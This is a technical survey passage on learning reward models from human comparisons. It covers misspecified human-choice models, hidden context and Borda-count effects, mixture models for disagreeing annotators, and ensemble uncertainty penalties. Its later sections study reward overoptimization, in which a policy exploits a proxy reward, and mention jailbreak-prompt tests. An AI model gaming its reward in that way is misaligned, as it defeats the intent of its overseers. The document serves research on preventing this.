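Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the model of choice do no harm. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what someone does over a series of steps, and a pairwise comparison is the special case with one step and two possible actions. Let f be the assumed rule that turns a reward into behavior, and let g be the real rule. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R₁ for which f(R₁) matches the observed behavior g(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward. The assumed rule is robust to the real one if every such R₁ is equivalent to R₂.

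The results use two kinds of equivalence between rewards. The weaker kind requires that two rewards have the same best policies, and the stronger requires that they put all policies in the same order. The table gives the results for the three usual rules. Boltzmann rationality makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected total reward after taking it and β measures how reliably people choose well. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With two responses and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The maximum-entropy rule assumes that people maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness.

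| Assumed rule | When the best policies are sure to be right | When the whole order is sure to be right |
|---|---|---|
| People always choose optimally | Only if the rule is exact | Never |
| Boltzmann rationality | If people take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | No simple condition | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

The difference between the two guarantees matters when a system must compare imperfect options. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and people offered all three choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. An engineer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and sets C's reward to 0 infers rewards of 0.92 for A and 0.41 for B. A is the best response under both the true and the inferred reward. But a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time has a true expected reward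 of 1.5, which is worse than the 2 from always giving B. Under the inferred reward, its expected reward is 0.46, which is better than B's 0.41.

RLHF can produce the wrong result even when the inferred rewards put policies in the right order. If the assumed β is half the true one, every inferred reward is twice as large as it should be. This weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward and, as with noisy rewards, changes the effect of a variance penalty.

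Skalse and Abate also prove that the usual rules are not robust if the learner has the wrong discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts, or is wrong about what actions lead to. This matters little for a reward model that scores one complete response, because the comparison has no later steps. It could matter when people judge or demonstrate long tasks.

### How far a small error can move the reward

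A choice model is never exactly right, so an engineer needs to know whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one negative and one positive result on this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any assumed rule of human choice and any dataset, they construct a human whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the rule in every situation and for every possible reward, but the squared error of the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible value. Their example, like that of Owhadi and colleagues, alters the density in a very narrow band around the observation. Hong and colleagues regard such a human as unlikely in practice, because the bias has to occur at exactly the actions in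 the dataset. The construction also does not apply to a choice between two responses, which leaves no room for a narrow band.

The positive result needs the loss to have enough curvature. With unlimited data, its proof takes two steps. Let L(θ) be the average loss of the assumed rule on people's real choices, and suppose that its curvature is at least c in every direction. The fitted value minimizes L, so

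L(θ_true) − L(θ_fit) ≥ (c/2)·‖θ_true − θ_fit‖²

The left side is also the KL divergence from people's real choices to the assumed rule at θ_true, minus the same divergence at θ_fit. Since the second divergence cannot be negative, the left side is at most the first one. Therefore

‖θ_true − θ_fit‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL(real choices ‖ assumed rule at θ_true)

The squared error is at most proportional to the choice model's error, measured in KL divergence, so reducing that divergence by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the unsquared error by a factor of 10.

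For the annotators who notice only the longer list, with half the comparisons differing by three sources, the divergence is 0.17 and the curvature between the fitted and true values is at least 0.15. The bound on the error is 1.5, and the actual error is 0.80. Hong and colleagues assume the curvature for every observation. Bradley–Terry can't meet that assumption when there are several features, because one comparison gives information about only one direction. The argument above requires the curvature only on average over comparisons. In a direction that the comparisons never vary, even the average curvature is zero, so there is no bound.

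Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that the distance between two sets of reward parameters is a poor measure of error, because two rewards can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own measure removes the parts of a reward that don't affect how policies rank and rescales the rest to length 1. It is 0 for two rewards that give the same ranking and 1 for two that give opposite rankings.

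By this measure, no continuous rule can guarantee an error below 1, however small the difference between assumed and real behavior. This is because people can be nearly indifferent between two responses. If response A has a reward of 10.01 and response B has 9.99, Bradley–Terry predicts that people pick A 50.5% of the time. If the rewards are swapped, it predicts 49.5%. A bias of one percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred order, which is the largest possible error under this measure.

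The two groups' theorems are compatible, because the reversal changes each reward by only 0.02, well within the bound of Hong and colleagues. Whether such a change matters depends on how the system uses the reward. A person who is almost indifferent loses little if the system picks the wrong response once. But under a KL penalty with weight 0.01, a reward gap of 0.02 multiplies the odds of one response over the other by 7.4, so strong optimization can turn a small bias into a consistent one.

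Skalse and Abate also show that any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce an error of at least 0.5. Suppose the learner assumes a factor of 0.99 and the true factor is 0.98. Under the learner's assumption, adding 0.99·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward does not change behavior, for any function Φ. Under the true factor, 0.01·Φ(next state) is left over, which can be as large as 10 per step if Φ can be as large as 1,000. The theorem is about what the learner could infer, so it allows rewards that most engineers would consider absurd. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is among them.

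### Simulated people with known rewards

Testing reward inference requires knowing the true reward, which can't be observed directly in real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people with known rewards and biases. They used 20 random environments with 10 states and two actions, and 64 possible reward functions. The simulated people were short-sighted, too optimistic, averse to losses or biased in other ways. The learner computed the exact posterior over the 64 rewards from up to 30 steps of behavior, so none of the error came from approximation.

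The score was the average of −log(posterior probability of the true reward), so lower is better. A learner that ignores the data and treats all 64 rewards as equally likely scores 4.16. When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, it sometimes scored worse than this, which means that observing people had made its estimate of the reward less accurate. In one illustration, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

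An approximately right model of the bias often worked much better. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. So did a learner that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a low discount factor instead of a fixed planning horizon.

Chan and colleagues also found that correctly modeled biases can make behavior more informative about the reward. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all of them. The learner scored 1.383, where lower is better and ignoring the data would score 1.386. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the learner scored 0.690, because the driver's behavior varied more with the reward.

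A person's options can also differ from those the learner assumes they have. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both, it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. An annotator who reads only the first paragraph of each response creates the same problem for a reward model.

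Repeated purchases make this error worse. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that the shopper values the cheap peanuts 2 points more or 2 points less than the flashy ones. Under Bradley–Terry, each purchase of the flashy packet multiplies the odds of the wrong hypothesis by 7.4. After ten purchases, the factor is almost 500 million. Even if the robot began 99.9% sure of the truth, it now puts the odds against the truth at about 500,000 to 1.

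Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through four 20-by-20 grids, some containing lava. The robot began with a uniform prior that included the true reward. They compared its performance when it was wrong about which routes the person had considered with its performance when it knew. The table gives the average loss of true reward from this mistake over 24 cases of each kind. A negative number means that the mistake helped.

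| Robot's assumed options compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so a few large losses account for the last figure. The worst loss was 24.7, and with so few cases the mean has a standard error of about 1.3. These large losses can happen when the person picks the best of several bad routes and every other route on the robot's list is better. The robot then concludes that the person chose the worst route on purpose. In one case it inferred that the person wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options instead of too few, since this makes such cases rarer.

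The choice sets in that table were random. In a separate test with a more realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the robot did not know this. The robot's posterior was wider than that of a robot with the right assumption, but it still made a bad decision, with a loss of 0.67.

Hong and colleagues tested their more encouraging theorem in simulations and on human data. In three small grid worlds, they varied how short-sighted the simulated person was and how much the person underestimated the chance of slipping. Small errors in the choice model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Results were similar in a spacecraft-landing game, where the unknown part of the reward was the position of the landing pad.

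Ten people played the landing game, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their combined play. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gradually changed the assumed model from a near-optimal player to the imitation of the humans, and the error in the inferred position fell as the model became more accurate. This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the unknown reward was a single number and the "true" human was the trained imitation, which the assumed model eventually matched exactly. None of these simulations involved language models, whose rewards depend on thousands of features.

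### Changing the prior or changing the choice model

A wider prior does not protect against these errors, because the data outweigh it and lead to the wrong answer. For the annotators who notice only the longer list, reducing λ from 1 to 0.001 changes the fitted reward by less than 0.0001 after 5,000 comparisons of each kind. Using a set of priors does not help either if they are all paired with the same likelihood, since the whole range of estimates converges to the same wrong value. The errors in the lava experiments occurred even though the prior was uniform and included the truth.

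A wider prior can make the problem worse. Grünwald and van Ommen tried several other priors in their regression problem, and most did not help. One that helped at first stopped working when they increased the share of easy points. For a single model with 50 inputs, tempering the likelihood by η gives the same average prediction as multiplying the prior variance by η, so in that respect the repair is equivalent to narrowing the prior. In the example with the wrong discount factor, a wide prior would also allow the absurdly large rewards that a narrow one would make improbable.

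The engineer can instead look for signs that the choice model is wrong. In the example, the fitted model predicts that annotators pick the longer list 64% of the time when it has one more source and 85% of the time when it has three more, but they actually pick it 80% of the time in both cases. With 5,000 comparisons of each kind, the standard error of each observed figure is about half a percentage point, so comparing the predicted and observed figures will reveal the misfit.

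A model can fit the data and still give the wrong reward. Suppose the engineer assumes that annotators sometimes answer at random and adds a parameter for how often they do. If 40% of answers are random and θ is very large, the model predicts 20% + 60% = 80% in both cases, which fits the data perfectly. But any sufficiently large θ fits almost equally well, so the prior again determines its size, and the true value of 1.39 is still ruled out. If the engineer instead assumes that annotators notice only which list is longer and treat the difference as one source, the fit is also perfect and θ comes out at 1.39. The engineer cannot tell from these comparisons which explanation is right.

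This is a small case of a general problem with learning a reward and a model of choice together from the same behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe theorems by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that a learner that simply prefers the simplest combination of the two can reach degenerate solutions. For example, a person who wants A and chooses well behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid A and chooses badly. To tell such explanations apart, the engineer needs evidence about how people choose that does not come from the same comparisons, such as tests in which the engineer already knows what the annotators want.

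## Studies of mixture models for people who disagree

A model of human choice can also go wrong when people have different rewards. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer response A to response B, and the other 40% always prefer B. In a second population, everyone has the same mild preference for A and picks it 60% of the time. If each annotator compares the pair once, a randomly chosen annotator picks A with probability 0.6 in both populations. The data therefore have the same distribution, and adding annotators does not help tell the populations apart.

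A Bradley–Terry model fits both populations with a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With a wide prior, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.20 after 100 comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000. This posterior is correct for the second population. In the first, nobody has a reward gap of 0.41, and the small standard deviation means only that the data determine the 60% figure well. A model that assumes one fixed reward, as those in *RewardUQ* do, therefore treats lasting disagreement between people as label noise. An ensemble, which can be seen as a mixture of point scores, has the same problem if all its members fit the same 60%.

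Asking each annotator the same question twice would separate the two populations. Annotators with firm preferences would always repeat their answer, while those with a mild preference would do so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The data therefore need to record which answers came from the same person, not just several people's labels for each pair. Fang and colleagues use such labels to calculate the share of annotators who preferred each response, but the split is 60/40 in both populations. One of their baselines takes a majority vote, which turns the 60% into 100%.

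*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise if it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and signal if annotators had to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Developers can often judge from the task which kind to expect, but they cannot infer it from the 60% figure.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what a reward model learns when its training data leaves out some of what affects people's choices. They call the missing information hidden context, which can be the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the annotator received. In their main example, a college admissions chatbot learns from students, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students.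 Training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly improves the answers for most students but badly hurts those who need the money.

They prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one chosen at random. Let p(a, c) be the probability that annotators prefer a to c, with p(a, a) = 1/2. Setting the slope of the training loss to zero, with a small penalty λ on squared scores, gives for every response a

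λ·r(a) + Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over all responses c. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, and the right side is the Borda count times the number of responses. A higher Borda count therefore always means a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give any response any score.

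The Borda count can differ greatly from the average value people place on a response. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, responses are numbers a between 0 and 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at a. From 0.8 up, half the people value it at 2a and half at zero, so the average value is still a. The Borda count is a + 0.1 below 0.8 and a/2 + 0.05 from 0.8 up, so a response at 0.5 scores higher (0.60) than one at 1.0 (0.55). The trained model's scores closely followed the Borda count.

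In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of people value response A at 0.5 and response B at 1. The other 10% also value A at 0.5, but they find B offensive and value it at −10. If everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, B wins 56% of comparisons, although its average value is −0.1. After 10,000 comparisons, a single reward model puts B ahead by 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a lower bound with k = 2 still favors B.

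The same paper shows that the ranking can depend on which other responses annotators see. In its example, half the people value the first response at 6 and the second at 1, while the other half value them at 3 and 9. The second response has the higher average value and a slightly higher Borda count. Adding a third response that everyone values at 2 reverses the Borda order, giving the first response 0.62 and the second 0.55, even though nobody likes the third response best.

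Under mild conditions, Borda counts and average values rank responses in the same order if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a distribution of values for each response. One version uses a Gaussian, like the noisy-reward models described earlier, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values. The spread of the distribution is meant to measure hidden context rather than lack of data.

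They tested the method on a public dataset in which annotators had labeled half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The models had no information about which criterion applied to each comparison. The test used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of these prompts for which a model scores a harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions rank responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution.

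| Model | Labels used in training | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

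Ranking responses by a low percentile cut the jailbreak rate from 25.1% to as little as 13.4% and lowered accuracy by about two points. The benefit came entirely from the low percentile, since both distributional models did worse than the single score when responses were ranked by their means. The assumed shape of the distribution also mattered, because the two models were trained on the same labels but their jailbreak rates at the low percentile differed by seven points.

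The assumed shape of the distribution also affects the diagnosis of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues report r², the share of the variation in value that comes from differences between responses and not from hidden context. It was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together with the Gaussian version, and 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 with fixed values. Both versions detect the mixing of instructions, but an r² of 0.53 is the result for the combined labels in the Gaussian version and for harmlessness labels alone in the fixed-value version.

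A predicted spread of rewards also does not identify the groups that produced it. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) simulated annotators with four different reward functions. An ordinary reward model averaged the four, and distributional preference learning predicted a wide spread without separating them. The paper's method, which infers a hidden variable describing the annotator and makes the reward depend on it, recovered all four.

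### When comparisons can reveal the groups

A mixture model assumes K groups, with a reward function for each:

P(A beats B) = Σ w_k·σ(θ_kᵀd)

Here w_k is the share of annotators in group k, θ_k is that group's reward weights and d is the difference between the two responses' features. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026) point out in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* that groups with exactly opposite preferences can cancel each other out. Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, two equally sized groups with weights θ and −θ together choose each response half the time, as a population with no preference would.

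Unequal groups are ambiguous too. If 60% of people value each extra source in a response at +5 and 40% value it at −5, then

0.6·σ(5d) + 0.4·σ(−5d) = 0.2·σ(5d) + 0.8 × 0.5

The right side describes a population in which 20% want more sources and 80% answer at random. If each person answers only once, no choice of pairs can distinguish this population from the one on the left side. Yet adding a source would displease 40% of people in the left-side population and nobody in the right-side one.

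Li and colleagues prove that a finite mixture is identifiable if no group is indifferent, no two groups are exact opposites, and the comparisons cover a full range of small feature differences in every direction. In that case, the choice probabilities determine the number of groups, their sizes and their rewards. The result also depends on each group's choices following the logistic curve. In the example, if a single Bradley–Terry reward predicts a 60% preference for one extra source, it predicts 77% for three, while the two-group model predicts 60% for both. But a single group that notices only which list is longer, like the annotators in the earlier example, would also give 60% for both.

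Without features to link the responses, a developer needs more comparisons of the same items. With two groups and n responses, the 2n − 1 unknowns are n − 1 reward differences for each group and the size of one group. Comparing every pair gives n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. Four responses therefore give six probabilities for seven unknowns, which is too few, while five give ten for nine. A review, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), reports that five responses are in fact enough if annotators compare every pair. This result, from *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022), holds generically, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero. Complete rankings give more information, because each comes from one person. According to the review, complete rankings of ten items generically identify up to 24 groups.

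Several comparisons per annotator also help. *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) models each person as a blend of types and requires at least two comparisons per person. *Preference Completion* (2015) assumes that everyone's scores are combinations of r basic patterns. It shows that about r × (1 + items/people) comparisons per person are necessary and, up to logarithmic factors, sufficient to learn each person's preferences. With 5 patterns, 1,500 people and 3,000 items, that is about 15 comparisons per person, before constants and logarithms.

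Assigning a person to a known group can take fewer answers. Suppose two groups of equal size prefer opposite responses, and each member picks their group's preferred response 80% of the time. One answer then identifies a person's group correctly 80% of the time, and the majority of seven answers does so 97% of the time. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that at least one answer from each person is needed.

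### How many groups there are

Most mixture reward models need the number of groups to be set in advance. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) sorts people into K clusters, assigning each person to the cluster whose reward function best fits their choices. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) uses clustering as a compromise between one reward for everyone and one for each person. *MiCRo* (2025) lets the sizes of its K groups vary with the prompt. It assigns a group to each annotation instead of each annotator, so it does not use information about which answers came from the same person.

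We cannot choose K by fit to the training data, because an extra group never makes the best fit worse. A Bayesian can instead put a prior on K and compute its posterior. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that this fails if the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong. If no finite mixture of the assumed shapes matches the true distribution exactly, but such mixtures can approximate it as closely as desired, then the posterior probability of every particular number of components goes to zero as data accumulate. This happens because the posterior concentrates ever closer to the true distribution, while mixtures with any fixed number of components can't get arbitrarily close to it, so the posterior shifts to larger and larger K.

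In simulations with 50 to 10,000 data points, Cai and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to data from one or two groups. When the groups were Gaussian, the posterior settled on the right number of groups. When they had a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the estimated number kept growing as data were added. Replacing just 1% of Gaussian data with Laplace data had the same effect. On gene data from mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the known number of cell types with 100 cells but was too high with more cells. Limiting the number of components does not solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the limit.

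The theorem applies to Gaussian mixtures fitted to ratings, but not directly to Bradley–Terry mixtures. It requires every mixture to have a unique description, which Bradley–Terry mixtures with opposed groups lack. It also requires components to degenerate as their parameters grow without limit, whereas a Bradley–Terry group comes to always make the same choice. A similar problem is still plausible for comparisons. If tastes vary gradually from person to person, a model in which all members of a group share one reward function may need more and more groups as the amount of data grows.

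### Priors on the groups

The Dirichlet process is a prior that sets no limit on the number of groups. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes using it to learn an unknown number of reward functions from behavior. People join groups one at a time. After n people have joined, the next one starts a new group with probability α/(n + α) and otherwise joins an existing group with probability proportional to its size. The concentration parameter α therefore expresses how much variety the analyst expects.

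Suppose 99 annotators clearly form one group that picks the response with more sources 80% of the time. The hundredth picks the response with fewer sources every time. A member of the existing group would make three such choices in a row with probability 0.8%, and someone with the opposite taste would do so with probability 51%. A new group is equally likely to have either taste. The table gives the posterior probability that the hundredth annotator prefers fewer sources.

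| α | Groups expected among 1,500 people | After 3 choices | After 6 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3% | 67% |
| 1 | 7.9 | 24% | 95% |
| 10 | 51 | 75% | 99.5% |

After three choices, an analyst with α = 0.1 would dismiss the answers as noise, and one with α = 10 would conclude that the annotator belongs to a minority. After ten choices, all three analysts would be more than 99% sure that the annotator has the minority taste. Answers from other people who share the majority's taste would not produce this agreement.

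Stick-breaking is an equivalent description of the process. The analyst breaks a random fraction off a stick of length 1 to get the first group's share, breaks a random fraction off the remainder for the second, and so on. On average, the first share is 1/(1 + α). In *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2021) warn that such priors are hard to specify and can substantially change the conclusions. They fit an approximate posterior by optimization and compute how fast a conclusion changes with α or with the distribution of the fractions, without refitting the model. An earlier version, Liu and Giordano's *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2018), applied this method to the expected number of clusters in a classic dataset of iris flowers and examined in particular how well these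 rates of change predict results under other priors.

The table shows why linear extrapolation needs checking. Extrapolating from α = 1 to α = 10 predicts 64 groups among 1,500 people, not far from the true 51. But it also predicts an impossible probability of 189% for the annotator who has made three choices.

Li and colleagues avoid choosing either K or α by estimating the whole distribution of reward weights, but they have to limit the size of the weights because otherwise the best fit may not exist, as in the example of ten wins out of ten. Single comparisons don't directly show how widely people's weights are spread, so they choose the limit by cross-validation. Their error bound shrinks as (log n)^(d+1)/n, where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features. With 60,000 comparisons and ten features, this expression is still about 5 million, so the theorem gives no useful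 guarantee for a reward head with thousands of features.

### One reward, but unequal care

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep a single reward function and assume that people differ in how reliably they follow it:

P(A beats B) = σ(g(x)·(r(A) − r(B)))

The scale g depends on a person's characteristics x, such as age and education. A person with a scale near zero answers almost at random, and a person with a negative scale tends to pick the worse response.

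Estimating g makes the reward less certain. For example, suppose the reward has one feature, and half the comparisons come from people whose scale is fixed at 1 and half from people whose scale is unknown. The second group's comparisons determine only the product of their scale and the reward, so they add nothing to what the first group's comparisons show about the size of the reward. If the two groups are equally reliable, the reward's standard deviation is 41% larger than it would be if the analyst knew this.

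In simulations, the 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value 95% of the time with 600 comparisons and 92% to 94% of the time with 200. The simulated people followed the assumed model exactly, so these results do not test whether differences in reliability explain why people disagree.

Liu, Lu and Sun then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of about 1,500 people in 75 countries. They estimated higher "rationality" for people aged 55 to 64 (+0.28 relative to the baseline group) and for those somewhat familiar with language models (+0.20), with narrow intervals around both figures. But a group that wants something different from the majority would also get a low "rationality" estimate. Reversing the signs of g and r leaves every choice probability the same, so the signs have to be chosen by convention, which Liu, Lu and Sun do by fixing the coefficient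 of one personal characteristic at 1. In a population divided into two opposed groups, such a convention can determine whose preferences count as the reward and who counts as irrational.

They also used the lower ends of their intervals to choose among 20 to 128 responses. They tested four selection rules with five numbers of responses each, and the cautious version of the rule scored higher on a separate reward model in 17 of the 20 cases. For plain best-of-n, the gain was 0.7% to 2.2%. Both versions used the same fitted reward, so the test shows a small benefit from caution but doesn't measure any benefit from modeling differences among people.

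### Avoid the response, ask more, or choose whom to satisfy

Two papers by the same group show that similar methods can come with different explanations of the uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to people's diverse backgrounds, while *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to having too few comparisons. In both, the policy avoids uncertain outcomes.

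The later explanation fits the mathematics better. The 2025 method counts comparisons as votes in a Beta distribution, the standard distribution for an unknown probability. Starting from a uniform prior, a 6–4 vote gives a standard deviation of 0.14 and a 600–400 vote gives 0.015, so the penalty for uncertainty nearly disappears even though opinion is just as divided.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separately measures disagreement within an ensemble and among annotators, then lowers an action's score for either. It assumes that both indicate how wrong the reward may be. This is reasonable when everyone can accept a safe alternative, such as refusing a jailbreak prompt.

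Choosing the response with the best 10th percentile across people works less well when every option hurts someone. Suppose 20% of students gain 10 from reading about Pell Grants and 80% lose 0.5. If leaving the information out counts as 0 for everyone, the 10th percentile of including it is −0.5, and a cautious system leaves it out. If including it counts as 0 instead, the 10th percentile of leaving it out is −10, and the system includes it. The students make the same choices in both cases. Comparisons determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant, so percentiles across people depend on which response the analyst treats as neutral.

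Asking more people reduces uncertainty that comes from lack of data. It will show whether the share who prefer A is closer to 55% or 65%, but it won't resolve a 60/40 disagreement. Asking the same people more questions can reveal groups with different preferences, but the developer still has to decide how to weigh them. Training a single reward model implicitly settles this by Borda count, which also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

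In the earlier example, the Borda count selects the offensive response, although the alternative has a higher average value and a higher value to the worst-off group. Giving each person the response they prefer would do better than giving everyone either one, with an average value of 0.95 compared with 0.5, but the system would need to know which group each user belongs to. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their choices.

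For a single user, disagreement in the population becomes epistemic uncertainty about that user, which asking the user a question can reduce. In the example, showing the potentially offensive response has the higher expected value only if the probability that the user would be offended is below 4.5%. That probability starts at 10%, so the system should be cautious at first. One answer that is 2.4 times as likely to come from the majority as from the minority would change the decision.

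## Experiments that optimize against an uncertain reward

Researchers test whether using reported uncertainty leads to a better policy by optimizing a policy against an uncertainty-penalized reward and scoring the result with a separate judge. The best-known tests, from 2023 and 2024, used reward models with between 7 million and 3 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the much larger models of 2026. The tests varied the penalty, the ensemble's size and random seeds, and the noise in the labels, but none varied the width of the prior.

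### Penalties on a five-member ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, adapted the proxy-and-gold design of Gao and colleagues. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on human preferences, to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on those labels. The five members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the initial weights of the scoring head and the order of the examples.

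The team optimized against the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple c of the variance. Hahami and colleagues later derived all three rules from one formula. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules showed no overoptimization. The mean showed none with clean labels but some when a quarter of the labels were wrong. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the reward's zero is set, which is arbitrary. A rise from 1.0 to 1.3 is 30%, but if 10 is added to every score, the same increase is less than 3%.

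Coste and colleagues tested the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules in reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF at the time. Without a KL penalty, both rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, and that larger penalty lowered the final gold score considerably.

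One likely reason for the difference is that PPO moves the policy much further from its starting point. Best-of-n with 12,500 samples has a KL divergence of at most 8.4, while some PPO runs passed 150 (measured with a different estimator, so the two figures are only roughly comparable). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* reports that best-of-n comes close to the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence, while PPO falls well short. PPO therefore has to move further for the same gain, into regions where the members have less training data resembling the responses they score.

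Ensembles of four and five members usually performed about equally well, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three. Most reasonable values of c, the weight on the variance penalty, also worked. One set of PPO runs used c = 0.1. At a KL weight of 0.01, the formula that ties the variance penalty to the KL penalty would set c = 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50, which is 500 times as large and therefore far more cautious than a setting that worked.

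With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean, but only about 20% when it maximized the mean minus 0.1 times the variance. The variance penalty kept the policy among responses on which the members agreed.

The noise in this experiment also changed the model of human choice. The team flipped a random quarter of the labels, regardless of how far apart the two gold scores were. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose the worse response mostly when the scores are close. The clean labels don't follow the formula either, because they always favor the response with the higher gold score. Without a third set of labels that follows the formula, the experiment cannot separate the effect of noisier data from the effect of a wrong choice model.

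### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues varied the source of an ensemble's diversity. From their 25 reward models of each size, they built "fine-tune ensembles", whose five members share a pretrained network, and "pretrain ensembles", whose five members come from separate pretraining runs. The pretraining seed changes both the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. Unlike Coste and colleagues, they trained their reward models on human judgments of summaries and dialogue.

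Their comparison of pretraining runs shows that a fine-tune ensemble misses much of the exaggeration in a reward model's scores. With 64 candidate summaries per post and reward models of 3 billion parameters, the winning summary beat an average one by 2.21 points when scored by the model that chose it, 1.96 when scored by other models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by models from different runs. A fine-tune ensemble would therefore detect less than half of the exaggeration that a pretrain ensemble detects. The gap persisted as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

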